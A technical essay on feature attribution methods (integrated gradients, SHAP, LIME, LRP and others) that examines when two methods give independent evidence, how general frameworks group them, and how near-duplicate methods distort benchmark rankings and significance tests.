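The half-copying pair in the table agrees 75% of the time, as does a pair of fully independent methods that are each right 86.5% of the time. An agreed pick is right in 79% of cases for the first pair and 99.7% for the second, but an analyst who sees only the picks can't tell the pairs apart. The high correlations between related methods in earlier sections are ambiguous in the same way, since they are consistent with either shared errors or shared accuracy.

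To tell the half-copying pair from the independent pair, an evaluator needs cases with known answers, where they can count how often both methods pick the same wrong feature. The half-copying pair does so 15.5% of the time and the independent pair 0.2% of the time, so in 200 test cases the first would make about 31 shared errors and the second most likely none. The relevant kind of independence is therefore independence *given the right answer*, which means that once the right answer is fixed, learning that one method erred should not make an error by the other more likely.

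Evaluators usually have to build in known answers. Sarpong and Commey describe one such protocol for text, developed by Bastings and colleagues. The evaluators plant words in the training data that reveal the label, verify that the trained model relies on them, and check whether each method ranks them near the top. If two methods miss the planted words in the same sentences, they share errors. But a prediction that depends on a single word is probably an easy case, and methods whose errors don't overlap there may still share errors on subtler predictions.

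### What independence has to mean

Philosophers of science have long studied this problem under the name *robustness analysis*. William Wimsatt argued in 1981 that a result deserves more trust when several independent procedures detect it, because they are unlikely to all fail in the same way. He also warned of false robustness. Many mathematical models in biology had seemed to show independently that group selection was weak, but they shared a simplifying assumption that biased them towards that answer.

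In *Robustness and Independent Evidence* (2017), Jacob Stegenga and Tarun Menon distinguish two meanings of independence. Lines of evidence may rest on different materials, assumptions or theories, or they may be probabilistically independent. The first doesn't guarantee the second, and Stegenga and Menon show that two lines of evidence that are independent only in the first sense can even support a hypothesis less together than each does alone. Attribution methods can easily look independent because they differ in the first sense, even when they are not probabilistically independent.

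Agreement between two methods can justify less confidence than a result from either method alone. Suppose two methods each name income as the top feature in 70% of the cases where it is and 30% of the cases where it isn't. One such result multiplies the odds that income is the top feature by 70/30, or about 2.3. Suppose also that when income is the top feature, the methods miss it in different cases, so both name it only 40% of the time. When it isn't, the same correlated feature causes both methods to make the same errors, so both name income in 30% of cases. Agreement on income therefore multiplies the odds by only 40/30, or about 1.3.

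Jonah Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018) offers a more practical approach, which is to ask which rival explanations of a result a further method could rule out. The three zeros for the loan applicant's income could mean that the model ignores income or that the score is flat above the ceiling. LRP couldn't separate these explanations, since it gives 0 under both. Occlusion gave a score of 2, which ruled out the explanation that the model ignores income.

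On this view, two methods are independent only with respect to a particular source of error. For example, a random-order sampler is a useful check on KernelSHAP for sampling error, but not for a bad baseline, because both methods use the same baseline.

### When disagreement is informative

The bound on two methods' accuracy assumed that they share an ideal, and the 42% figure assumed a single right answer. Many pairs of attribution methods meet neither assumption. Sarpong and Commey state in their Principle 1 that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a value function, baseline, path and perturbation distribution. Otherwise, they write, it "reflects the choices, not the model". The gradient of 0 and the Shapley value of 2.5 for income are an example of such a disagreement.

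Shared settings have the opposite effect on agreement. The more settings two methods share, the more ways they can both be wrong for the same reason, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

All nine methods in the first section gave the loan applicant's debt an attribution of −1. Some used the gradient at the input, some averaged it elsewhere, and others removed features, so the result can't be due to any of those choices. But every method that used a baseline used the same one, the empty applicant, and a baseline with more debt would have reversed the sign.

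Principle 1 goes too far in one respect, because disagreement between methods can reveal facts about the model or the data. With a zero baseline, gradient × input assigns income an attribution of 0, and integrated gradients assigns it 2.4. The two methods differ only in where they evaluate the gradient, so they would have to agree on a linear model. Their disagreement therefore proves that the gradient changes between the baseline and the applicant, and here it reveals the ceiling. Similarly, a gap between interventional and conditional Shapley values reveals that the features are correlated.

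At the other extreme, if two correct methods share a target and every setting, any disagreement between them is mostly sampling error, which more samples would reduce. The most useful comparisons are between these extremes, where the methods differ in one known setting.

| What the two methods share | If they agree | If they disagree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target and every setting | The estimates have probably converged | Sampling error, a poor approximation or a bug |
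| Everything except one setting | The result doesn't depend on that setting here | The model or the data make that setting matter |
| Very little | The result holds under several meanings of importance | Nobody can tell which difference is responsible |

### Training a model until its explanations agree

Agreement also depends on the model. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the attribution methods fixed and trained networks so that the methods' explanations would agree. Their training loss combines the usual penalty for wrong predictions with a penalty for low correlation between the gradient and integrated gradients, and a weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. They used three small tabular datasets with six or seven features each, on bank marketing, Californian housing and electricity.

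With $\lambda = 0.5$, the trained pair's pairwise rank agreement on unseen housing data rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which the loss did not include, rose from 56% to 79%. Random orders agree on half of all pairs, so these two had started close to chance. As tau, the rise was from about 0.12 to 0.58.

So the gains carried over to methods outside the training loss. SmoothGrad is still closely related to that loss, since it averages gradients and the loss was built on them. LIME and SHAP are a better test because neither needs gradients. Their agreement also rose with $\lambda$ on all three datasets, but these two methods are related to each other as well.

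The consensus lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points on the electricity data, and the networks stayed more accurate than logistic regression on all three datasets.

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested whether consensus training had made the explanations uninformative by adding features of pure noise to the data. On the electricity data, LIME put at least one noise feature in its top five for 11.8% of inputs after normal training and 9.1% after consensus training. For SmoothGrad on the bank data, the figure fell from 43.1% to below 1%. These results rule out a complete breakdown, but the test is fairly easy to pass and doesn't show that the methods rank the useful features correctly.

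Greater linearity, as Schwarzschild and colleagues measured it on planes through three random data points, isn't enough to explain the gains in agreement from consensus training. Many methods coincide on linear models, and consensus training did make the networks' outputs closer to linear. But ordinary weight decay, which penalises large weights, had a similar effect on linearity with almost no gain in agreement. It may matter more whether the gradient stays constant between each input and its baseline, which is closer to what the consensus loss rewards.

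Training a model to make its explanations agree can produce real agreement, because methods that measure different things give more similar results when a model behaves more simply. But that agreement is no longer an independent check on the model's explanations, nor is it evidence about the original model, whose explanations disagreed. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained with only one pair of methods and didn't test whether people make better judgements about the resulting models.

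### Two methods that fail together

Integrated gradients and SHAP share a serious failure, although an analyst might reasonably count them as two opinions because they differ in code and generally in the quantity they compute. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove this shared failure in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorem covers every method that satisfies completeness and a form of linearity. This form of linearity requires that if a model is a sum of separate terms, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own term. Integrated gradients and interventional SHAP meet both conditions.

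Suppose a bank's score is such a sum, and its income term is 0 for the empty applicant and 2 for an applicant with an income of 3. Any complete and linear method must then give income an attribution of 2. But the term could rise steadily to 2, or it could rise to 3 at an income of 2 and then fall back to 2. A little more income would raise the applicant's score under the first model and lower it under the second. Integrated gradients and SHAP both give income an attribution of 2 in either case, so neither method distinguishes the two models. The gradient does, because it is positive in the first model and negative in the second.

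Bilodeau and colleagues prove this in general. For any feature score and any model behaviour near the input, some model has that behaviour and receives that score from *every* complete and linear method. This holds if the class of models is rich enough, as it is for reasonably sized neural networks, and the baseline data extend beyond the region near the input. Agreement among these methods, however close, therefore guarantees nothing about how the model responds to small changes in the feature. Sarpong and Commey cite the paper as showing that disagreement between methods is unavoidable, but its proof relies on models on which all these methods agree.

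This is a worst-case result, and attribution methods might be more reliable on trained networks. For a simple family of one-feature polynomials with a random coefficient, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the sign of the attribution differs from the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used attribution methods to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. To get the correct answers, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the output.

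SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but were no better than guessing on images. The experiments scored each method separately, so the results don't show how often SHAP and integrated gradients were wrong about the same feature.

Both methods still divide up the difference between an input and a baseline, as designed, but they fail together when someone uses that division to predict the effect of a small change. If an applicant wants to know whether more income would help, a second complete and linear method is a poor check on the first. Changing the income and rerunning the model answers the question directly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for ten features and a model whose output changes gradually, about 20,000 such runs would detect sensitivity to small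 changes more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

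## When should two methods count as separate?

Whether two methods count as separate depends on what they share and what the count is for, so comparing their code or scores isn't enough to decide. Integrated gradients and SHAP run different code and usually return different scores, but neither is much of a check on the other when an applicant asks what a small raise would do. KernelSHAP and an exact Shapley calculation aim at identical scores, but a study of KernelSHAP's accuracy has to list both.

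Three questions cover most of what they can share:

- Do they have the same target quantity?
- Do the same things make them go wrong?
- Do they use the same settings, such as the baseline, the rule for masking (filling in missing features) and the grouping of features?

### Shared targets, errors and settings

Two methods have the same target if unlimited computation would make their scores equal. Whether they do can depend on the model and even on the input. Suppose a loan applicant has income, savings and debt of 1 each. Income and savings add up to 2, well below the ceiling of 4, so the model is linear between the empty applicant and this one. Eight of the nine methods in the first section give exactly 1 for income, 1 for savings and −1 for debt. The ninth, SmoothGrad, gives income 0.92 because some of its noisy copies of the input cross the ceiling. For the original applicant, with income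 3 and savings 2, the same eight methods gave income five different scores.

Methods with different targets can still go wrong for the same reason. LIME and KernelSHAP both query the model on artificial inputs that combine some of the applicant's features with values from elsewhere. Sarpong and Commey describe how Slack and colleagues exploited this by training models that discriminate on realistic inputs but not on artificial ones. Both methods then produced explanations that showed no sign of discrimination, so an auditor could not have detected it by checking one method against the other.

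The gradient and SmoothGrad share another error where the model is flat. Sarpong and Commey use the function $1 - e^{-5x}$, which rises from 0 to 0.99 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is almost flat by the end. At $x = 1$, the gradient is 0.034, while integrated gradients gives 0.99. SmoothGrad, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, raises the score only to 0.038.

Integrated gradients can make this error too if it takes too few steps. Suppose the software evaluates the gradient at the end of each step. With one step, it computes gradient × input and gets 0.034. Ten steps give 0.77 and fifty give 0.94. Integrated gradients is therefore more similar to gradient × input when it takes few steps than when it takes many.

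Running the same method with a different baseline changes its target. Two different methods can also both mislead if they share a badly chosen baseline. Feature grouping can make one calculation look like two. XRAI, an image method, adds up the integrated gradients of the pixels in a region and divides by the region's area. A region of 100 pixels with a total of 10 scores 0.1, and a region of 10 pixels with a total of 4 scores 0.4, so XRAI ranks the second region first even though the first has the larger total. Ranking the regions by either total or XRAI score adds no information about the model beyond the pixel scores.

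### One pair, several counts

With 15 features, an exact Shapley calculation needs the model's output for 32,768 subsets, while KernelSHAP might estimate the same values from 2,000. The two should count as separate methods in a comparison of speed and accuracy. Measuring KernelSHAP's error also requires the exact values.

In a test of corroboration, they are one witness, because their agreement confirms only that KernelSHAP used enough samples.

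Agreement between KernelSHAP and exact Shapley values belongs with the figures on self-agreement, not in an average across methods, because any gap between the two is estimation error. Combining their scores is usually a mistake. If a KernelSHAP run has an error with a standard deviation of 0.2, averaging it with the exact scores leaves an error of 0.1, while the exact scores alone have none. Averaging two independent KernelSHAP runs reduces the error from 0.2 to 0.14, so running the same method twice can be useful for improving precision.

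By contrast, running integrated gradients with a zero baseline and with an average baseline uses one algorithm to answer two questions. If the average applicant matches the second reference applicant from earlier, the loan applicant's debt scores −1 against the zero baseline and +1 against the average one.

A speed test gains nothing from listing both baselines, because the algorithm does the same work each time. A survey of agreement can list both, but a low correlation between them would measure how different the questions are. As corroboration, the second run is useful only for showing whether a finding depends on the choice of baseline. Income has a positive score under both baselines, but the sign of the debt score changes. Both runs use the same gradient code and straight paths, so they can't expose a fault in the code or in the use of straight paths.

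Even this count can change with the data. When features are standardised, the two baselines are identical, so the second run duplicates the first.

### Five common pairs

The five pairs below come up often in comparisons. LRP-0 is the basic LRP rule.

| Pair | Same target? | What can mislead both | Settings that often differ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME and KernelSHAP | No, under LIME's defaults | Odd behaviour on artificial inputs | Sample weights, penalty, bins |
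| Integrated gradients and GradientSHAP | Yes with one common baseline, otherwise no | Faults in the gradients or the straight path | Baseline, number of samples |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | Yes with one nonlinear layer, roughly in many deeper networks, no with gates or attention | A poor baseline | Usually none |
| Gradient and SmoothGrad | Only if the noise is tiny or the model is linear nearby | A wide flat stretch around the input | Noise level |
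| Gradient × input and LRP-0 | Yes, in ReLU networks | Everything except bugs in one program | None |

These answers give different counts for different purposes. The middle column of the next table covers both average agreement and combined scores, on the principle that each distinct target should count once.

| Pair | Comparing speed and accuracy | Averaging agreement or scores | Corroborating a finding |
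| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME and KernelSHAP | Two, each checked against its own exact answer | Two | Two if the worry is how LIME weights its samples, one if it is artificial inputs |
| Integrated gradients and GradientSHAP, one baseline | Two | One | One |
| Integrated gradients and GradientSHAP, many baselines | Two | Two | Two if the worry is the baseline, otherwise one |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | Two | One if they match on the model in question, otherwise two | One if the worry is the baseline, two if it is DeepLIFT's layer-by-layer shortcut |
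| Gradient and SmoothGrad | Two | Two, or one if the noise hardly changes the ranking | Two if the worry is a local kink, one if it is a wide flat stretch |
| Gradient × input and LRP-0, ReLU network | One, unless the programs differ in speed | One | One |

Koenen and Wright merge two of these pairs. Their networks use only ReLUs, so gradient × input and LRP-0 share a row in their results. One figure also shows integrated gradients but omits DeepLIFT, because the two behaved so similarly. Merging gradient × input with LRP-0 is safe for any ReLU network because the two are proven to be equivalent there. Replacing DeepLIFT with integrated gradients relies on results from a regression network trained on 2,000 cases, so evaluators have to check it again for each new kind of model.

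This is easy to check because neither method involves sampling. Once integrated gradients is run with enough steps to satisfy completeness, any gap between the two methods is a real difference. Their average tau on DistilBERT was 0.113, so they count as separate methods for that model.

A high correlation on one test isn't enough to justify merging integrated gradients and GradientSHAP. In simulations that compared scores with true effects, Koenen and Wright found hardly any difference between methods with a single average baseline, such as integrated gradients, and methods that average over many baselines, such as GradientSHAP. In another test, only the 10 even-numbered features out of 20 affected the outcome, and they scored each method by how well its ten highest-ranked features matched those ten. Here, the single-baseline methods did markedly worse. An evaluator who had merged the two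 methods after the correlation test would have missed this difference.

The same test separates the gradient from SmoothGrad. Both identified the relevant features almost perfectly when the effects were linear. With categorical features, the gradient still did well but SmoothGrad didn't, and Koenen and Wright suspect that the noise it adds was too large for features that take only a few values.

SmoothGrad can be a useful check on the gradient of a ReLU network. The network's output is piecewise linear, so the gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the boundaries. Sarpong and Commey explain that this lets an attacker change an attribution drastically with a tiny change to the input. SmoothGrad makes these jumps smaller by averaging the gradient over nearby points. If SmoothGrad and the gradient agree, the result is unlikely to be specific to the piece that contains the input.

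It matters which version of SmoothGrad was used, though. The ordinary version averages noisy gradients, which gives the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the model. Some implementations average the absolute values instead, and Sarpong and Commey point out that the result isn't the gradient of any smoothed model. If a feature's gradient is +1 at half of the noisy points and −1 at the other half, the ordinary version gives 0 and the absolute version gives 1.

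### How the general frameworks group methods

Several teams have tried to describe many methods in a single framework, which would avoid the need to compare them pair by pair. Their frameworks classify methods by different properties, and some pairs that are grouped together in one framework are separated in another.

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) covers 26 methods that simulate the absence of features. It describes each method by how it removes features, which model behaviour it explains, and how it summarises the effect of removal. LIME and KernelSHAP can remove features in the same way and explain the same prediction, but they summarise the results differently. The framework leaves out methods that use gradients or backward propagation rules.

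A year later, in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju described eight methods, including several gradient methods, as ways of fitting a simple model to a complicated one near the input. The methods differ in which nearby points they use and how they measure the error. If the simple model is linear and the error is the squared distance between gradients, the best fit is the average gradient over those points. The gradient and SmoothGrad then differ only in how widely the points are spread. Han and colleagues also proved that no method fits best in every neighbourhood, which gives users a reason to choose a method based on the neighbourhood they care about.

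Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, split the model's output into the terms of a Taylor expansion around the baseline. Each term is a product of powers of the features, and each attribution method divides the terms among the features by its own rule. Suppose a term involves $m$ features and feature $i$ has exponent $k_i$. The share that feature $i$ gets is

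- the whole term under occlusion;
- $k_i / \sum_j k_j$ of it under integrated gradients;
- $1/m$ of it under the Shapley value.

With a zero baseline, gradient × input fits the same pattern with a share of $k_i$, because differentiating $x_i^{k_i}$ and multiplying by $x_i$ multiplies the term by $k_i$. For $x_1^2x_2$ at (2, 3), the shares reproduce the earlier scores for $x_1$: 24 for gradient × input, 12 for occlusion, 8 for integrated gradients and 6 for the Shapley value. (Deng and colleagues describe gradient × input differently, as a single first-order term, but they take its derivative at the input while the other terms take theirs at the baseline.)

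Deng and colleagues give integrated gradients and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule the same formula, and likewise pair the Shapley value with DeepSHAP. But the formulas for the two backward methods, DeepLIFT Rescale and DeepSHAP, describe only one layer at a time. The equality within each pair can fail across several layers, as it did for the earlier network with two nonlinear layers. Merging methods because their formulas match would therefore merge too many.

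Their experiments don't cover this case either. They tested seven methods, none of them a backward method, on polynomials and on a three-layer network that recognises handwritten digits. The formulas matched the real attributions to within 3%. But the formulas included only first- and second-order terms, and each baseline was the input plus random noise. The test therefore gives little evidence about a distant baseline such as a black image, where higher-order terms can dominate.

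*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) builds on a framework from Fumagalli and colleagues (2025) that describes a method by four choices: whether it explains one prediction or the whole model, whether it scores single features or groups, which masking rule it uses, and how it treats interactions. The first two choices determine what is being explained. A *pure* effect measures a feature on its own, a *full* effect measures it with all the others present, and a *partial* effect is the Shapley value. For the original loan applicant, income has a pure effect of 3, a partial effect of 2.5 and a full effect of 2, all with the same baseline.

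Herbinger and colleagues say that two explanations of the same topic disagree only if they differ because of the masking rule or the treatment of interactions. By this definition, KernelSHAP with ten samples never disagrees with an exact calculation, however much their scores differ. The definition is a good test of whether two methods share a target, but it doesn't cover errors.

GRANITE also looks for parts of the data in which two methods agree. One of its examples contains the term $3x_1x_2$, where $x_2$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability and $x_1$ averages zero. Over the whole dataset, the pure effect of $x_1$ is zero because the cases with $x_2 = 1$ cancel those with $x_2 = -1$, while its full effect is $3x_1x_2$. If the data is split by the value of $x_2$, the two effects are equal within each half (both are $3x_1$ when $x_2 = 1$), so methods that are separate on the whole dataset become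 duplicates.

The masking rules behave in the same way. The model also adds $x_3 + 2x_4$, where $x_3$ is 1 or −1 and $x_4$ is scattered around $x_3$ with a standard deviation of 1. For a case with $x_4 = 1$, the pure effect of $x_4$ is 2 under the marginal rule and about 2.76 under the conditional rule, because the conditional rule also counts what $x_4$ indicates about $x_3$. Once the cases are split by $x_3$, the two rules give the same values. However, a feature's contribution then measures its effect relative to similar cases only, so it no longer gives users a comparison with the whole population.

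Sarpong and Commey describe a method by five choices: the value function, the reference (the baseline), the path from baseline to input, the distribution of perturbed inputs, and the conservation rule, which determines what quantity a backward method passes from layer to layer. Not every method needs all five. This is the broadest of the frameworks here and the only one that covers all five pairs.

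The choices describe what a method did, but different choices can still produce the same scores. LRP-0 has a conservation rule and gradient × input doesn't, yet they are identical in a ReLU network. Sarpong and Commey also sort methods into four families. They put GradientSHAP in the Shapley family and expected gradients in the path family, although they print the same formula for both. They also rate the two differently in their table of axioms, listing expected gradients as continuous in the input and GradientSHAP as only conditionally so.

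The table below shows how the frameworks that cover gradient methods treat the five pairs. It also includes Koenen and Wright's four groups.

| Pair | Han and colleagues | Deng and colleagues | Sarpong and Commey | Koenen and Wright |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME and KernelSHAP | Different weights on nearby points | LIME not covered | Different families | Not grouped |
| Integrated gradients and GradientSHAP | GradientSHAP not covered | Same shares, several baselines | Different families | Different groups |
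| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | DeepLIFT not covered | Same formula | Different families | Same group |
| Gradient and SmoothGrad | Different spread of points | Not covered | Same family | Same group |
| Gradient × input and LRP-0 | LRP not covered | Same formula | Same family | Same group |

Every framework that covers gradient × input and LRP-0 groups them together. The frameworks disagree about integrated gradients. Koenen and Wright group it with DeepLIFT and apart from GradientSHAP, while Sarpong and Commey group it with neither. On the text models discussed earlier, integrated gradients agreed more closely with GradientSHAP than with DeepLIFT, which supports pairing it with GradientSHAP. On an additive model with differing baselines, the evidence could easily support pairing it with DeepLIFT instead. No fixed list of families will suit every comparison, so each family should probably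 be reported with the model and settings for which it holds.

### Does unification leave only one method?

If fourteen methods are all weighted sums of the same Taylor terms, one could argue that they are a single method and that any higher count is arbitrary.

The methods still differ in their weights, as Deng and colleagues say themselves. Scores of 24, 12, 8 and 6 for the same feature of the same model are different results. Deng and colleagues also treat the methods as distinct after unification, since they grade them by whether they leave out part of the model's output, give credit to features that took no part in an effect, or fail to hand out an effect in full. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value pass. Occluding a whole patch of an image fails because every pixel in the patch also gets credit for its neighbours' effects.

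Fitting into the framework is also a weak condition. Any method that is linear in the model splits a sum of terms among the features by splitting each term separately, so it has weights. Even a useless method that always gives the entire output to the first feature fits, with a weight of 1 for that feature and 0 for the rest. The Shapley value fits too, but it would be odd to call the two the same method.

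The objection holds for simple models. On a linear model, most of the weights the methods use make no difference, and many of the methods return identical scores. An average over ten methods may then combine perhaps two distinct sets of scores, one from the plain gradient methods and one from the methods that estimate contributions. The number of distinct methods in a comparison therefore depends partly on the model.

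### Should every named tool count?

One could say that a comparison should count integrated gradients and GradientSHAP separately, regardless of how they are related mathematically, because people choose among named tools and software libraries offer these two as separate functions.

A study that measures how often two tools conflict in practice should count near-copies as separate tools, but it should weight each pair by how often people use it. Suppose A and its near-copy have a tau of 0.9, and both have a tau of 0.2 with B. The plain average over the three pairs is 0.43. If nine out of ten users who run two tools include B, the average across users is 0.27. The plain average is too high both for these users and for the two distinct methods, whose tau is 0.2.

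A study of tools should also test them as people run them, with the default baseline and number of samples. GradientSHAP is noisier with Captum's default of five samples than with five hundred. Krishna and colleagues raised the number of samples until the scores stabilized, which is the right choice for comparing methods but does not show what users who keep the default see.

Counting methods by name can also give a total that is too high or too low. GradientSHAP and expected gradients are two names for one formula, while "SmoothGrad", "LRP" and "TreeSHAP" each cover several formulas.

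Whether users can choose between two methods does not matter for corroboration. If an analyst runs gradient × input and LRP-0 on a ReLU network and gets the same ranking, the second run is a useful check on the two implementations, because a mismatch would have revealed a bug, but the analyst still has only one piece of evidence about the model.

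## How do near-duplicates distort rankings and combined explanations?

Suppose a benchmark tests two attribution methods, A and B, on five datasets. A scores better on three and B on two, so A leads with a mean rank of 1.4 against 1.6. Someone then adds a near-copy of B that always ranks just below it.

| | Rank on the three datasets where A beats B | Rank on the two where B beats A | Mean rank |
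| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 3 | 1.8 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Copy of B | 3 | 2 | 2.6 |

B now leads, although A's and B's scores haven't changed. A method's mean rank is 1 plus the share of datasets on which each rival beats it, summed over all rivals. The copy beats A on 40% of the datasets, which adds 0.4 to A's mean rank. It never beats B, so B's mean rank stays the same.

A copy exactly as good as B would beat B about half the time. That would add 0.5 to B's mean rank and 0.4 to A's, so A would keep its lead. The distortion in B's favour comes from weaker variants, such as a noisy estimate of the same quantity or an approximation that needs less compute.

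Ranking methods by mean rank is the Borda count, a voting rule, with datasets as voters and methods as candidates. Candidates are clones if every voter ranks them next to each other. In 1987 the economist Nicolaus Tideman proposed that voting rules should satisfy *independence of clones*, meaning that adding a clone should not change whether any non-clone wins. The Borda count fails this test, as the example shows.

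Adding weak variants of a method can improve its standing by mean rank, but adding strong variants can hurt its standing by number of first places. For example, if B wins four of seven datasets and A wins three, a good copy of B could take two of B's wins and leave A in the lead.

### Significance tests based on mean ranks

Researchers often test whether a gap between two mean ranks is larger than chance would produce. The usual test requires the gap to exceed

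$$z^*\sqrt{\frac{m(m+1)}{6n}},$$

where $m$ is the number of methods, $n$ the number of datasets and $z^*$ a cutoff from the normal distribution. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, advise against this test because its verdict on two methods depends on which others are in the comparison.

In one of their cases, a researcher compares a new method and $k$ weaker variants of it with an existing method. The new method ranks one place below the existing method when it loses, but $k + 1$ places above it when it wins, because the variants fill the places in between. Each win therefore counts $k + 1$ times as much as a loss. With three variants, the new method gets the better mean rank if it wins on more than a fifth of the datasets.

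Suppose two methods each win on 10 of 20 datasets, so neither is better. If the comparison also includes three weaker variants of one of them, the gap between the two methods' mean ranks is 1.5. That exceeds the threshold of about 1.4 after a correction for multiple comparisons, so the difference counts as statistically significant.

The problem also appears in real data. Benavoli and colleagues compared seven classifiers on 54 datasets. The difference between two of them, naive Bayes and hidden naive Bayes, was significant when the test also included a J48 decision tree and a method called AODE, but not when J48 graft, a variant of J48, replaced AODE. The difference was significant with seven of the ten possible pairs of additional classifiers.

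They recommend comparing two methods with tests that use only those two methods' results. The sign test counts wins, but it often misses real differences. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also uses the size of the differences and is more sensitive, but it assumes that they are symmetrically distributed. For the two Bayes classifiers, it gives a p-value of 0.0002 regardless of which other methods are in the comparison.

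A copy can still change whether a difference counts as significant through the correction for multiple comparisons, as *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation* (2023) points out. Suppose B beats A with a p-value of 0.03, which is significant at the 0.05 level if they are the only two methods. Adding a weaker copy of B raises the number of comparisons from one to three. Holm's correction then compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the last with 0.05. B against its copy has a tiny p-value and passes the first threshold. If the copy is about as good as A, B against A has the second-smallest p-value. Its 0.03 is above the threshold of 0.025, so the difference is no longer significant.

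### The method lists of three benchmarks

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) presents LATEC, a benchmark that covers images, 3D volumes and point clouds (shapes stored as sets of points). *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) uses tabular data. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tests methods mainly on small, hand-built networks whose correct attributions are mostly known. All three benchmarks include related methods.

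| Benchmark | Entries | Related entries | Published summary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LATEC | 17 | Integrated gradients, GradientSHAP, DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP; LIME and KernelSHAP; three class-activation methods; three attention methods | Mean rank across measures |
| OpenXAI | 6 and a random baseline | Gradient and SmoothGrad; gradient × input and integrated gradients | Mean score on each measure |
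| XAI-Units, tabular tests | 7 | Two versions of LIME; KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling; gradient × input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | Mean score on each test |

Of the three, only LATEC has a summary that could change if a copy of a method were added. Klein and colleagues rank the methods on each measure and average the ranks. They left out SmoothGrad versions of the methods because smoothing didn't substantially improve faithfulness or robustness, and this also kept many near-copies out of the ranking. They found that the SHAP methods perform very differently from one another and advise using several. But each of the 17 entries has its own place in the ranking, whether or not it is related to another.

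The published ranks for point clouds, which cover 14 methods and 11 faithfulness measures, show the effect of near-duplicates. LIME ranks first, just ahead of guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. Recalculating the ranks without some of the related methods gives the following mean ranks.

| Methods in the ranking | LIME | Guided backpropagation |
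| --- | --- | --- |
| All 14 | **5.18** | 5.27 |
| Without GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP | 4.82 | **4.55** |
| Without integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | **4.36** | 4.64 |
| Without all four | 4.00 | **3.91** |

First place depends on which related methods are included, and so does the order of KernelSHAP and gradient × input. KernelSHAP trails gradient × input, 7.0 to 6.7, in the full ranking, but the two tie at 5.0 when the four related methods are removed. These gaps are too small for the order to be reliable anyway. Klein and colleagues report significance tests, but they apply them to the ranks, which already depend on the list of methods.

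The related methods in LATEC aren't clones in Tideman's sense, because clones must be neighbours in every ranking. Integrated gradients and GradientSHAP rank next to each other on only 5 of the 11 measures, and on one they rank 6th and 13th. The guarantee that comes with a clone-independent voting rule therefore doesn't apply to them.

OpenXAI reports average scores, so adding a method doesn't change the scores of the others, but duplicates show up as repeated rows. For a logistic regression on credit data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients have identical scores on all eight faithfulness measures, and gradient × input and SHAP differ by at most 0.01. The seven rows contain about four distinct results. LIME ranks fourth of seven if every row is counted, but second of four if the matching rows are merged.

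Integrated gradients unexpectedly matches the plain gradient here. With a zero baseline, it should rank the features of a logistic regression in the same order as gradient × input. The match suggests that the software left out the final multiplication by the input, so a method's name is not a reliable way to tell which rows are duplicates.

**XAI-Units** also reports separate scores, and Lee and colleagues say they don't claim to offer a definitive ranking. On the handmade tabular networks, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients have the same score in seven of eight tests. In the eighth, DeepLIFT has an error of 62.9 and integrated gradients has an error of 0. Lee and colleagues traced this difference to the way Captum normalises DeepLIFT's scores. When they corrected the normalisation, DeepLIFT's error also fell to 0.

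KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling estimate the same Shapley values but often score very differently. In a test where some features cancel the effects of others, KernelSHAP has an error of 0.470 and Shapley value sampling has an error of 0.055. Much of this gap is probably estimation error. Merging the two rows would hide a large practical difference.

### What the immune summaries cost

Adding near-duplicate methods doesn't change a method's raw scores, but raw scores are hard to combine across tests. Averaged over the eight handmade tests in XAI-Units, DeepLIFT would come last by a wide margin, with a mean error of 8.1 against 0.26 for integrated gradients. Nearly all of DeepLIFT's error comes from the one test with the normalisation problem. Klein and colleagues chose ranks because the raw scores of their measures can be extremely skewed and have no meaning by themselves.

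Near-duplicates also don't affect head-to-head comparisons, because the number of datasets on which method A beats method B doesn't depend on other methods. But these comparisons don't account for the size of each win, and they may not produce a ranking. In LATEC, for example, the top three methods for point clouds form a cycle. LIME beats guided backpropagation on 6 of 11 measures, guided backpropagation beats DeepLIFT on 7, and DeepLIFT beats LIME on 6.

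*Nash averaging*, which Balduzzi and colleagues proposed in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018), can handle cycles and copies. It is based on a game in which two players each choose a method, and the payoff is the margin by which one player's method beats the other's. Each method's rating is its average margin against the mixture of methods that the players would choose under best play.

In the opening example, both players would always choose A, which beats B by three datasets to two. A's rating is 0 and B's is −0.2, with or without the copy. Because only results against A count, the copy also gets −0.2, even though B beats it on every dataset.

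Another version of the game, in which one player chooses a method and the other a dataset, also adjusts for duplicate datasets. Head-to-head counts don't, so if the benchmark in the opening example included each of B's two winning datasets twice, B would win four of seven.

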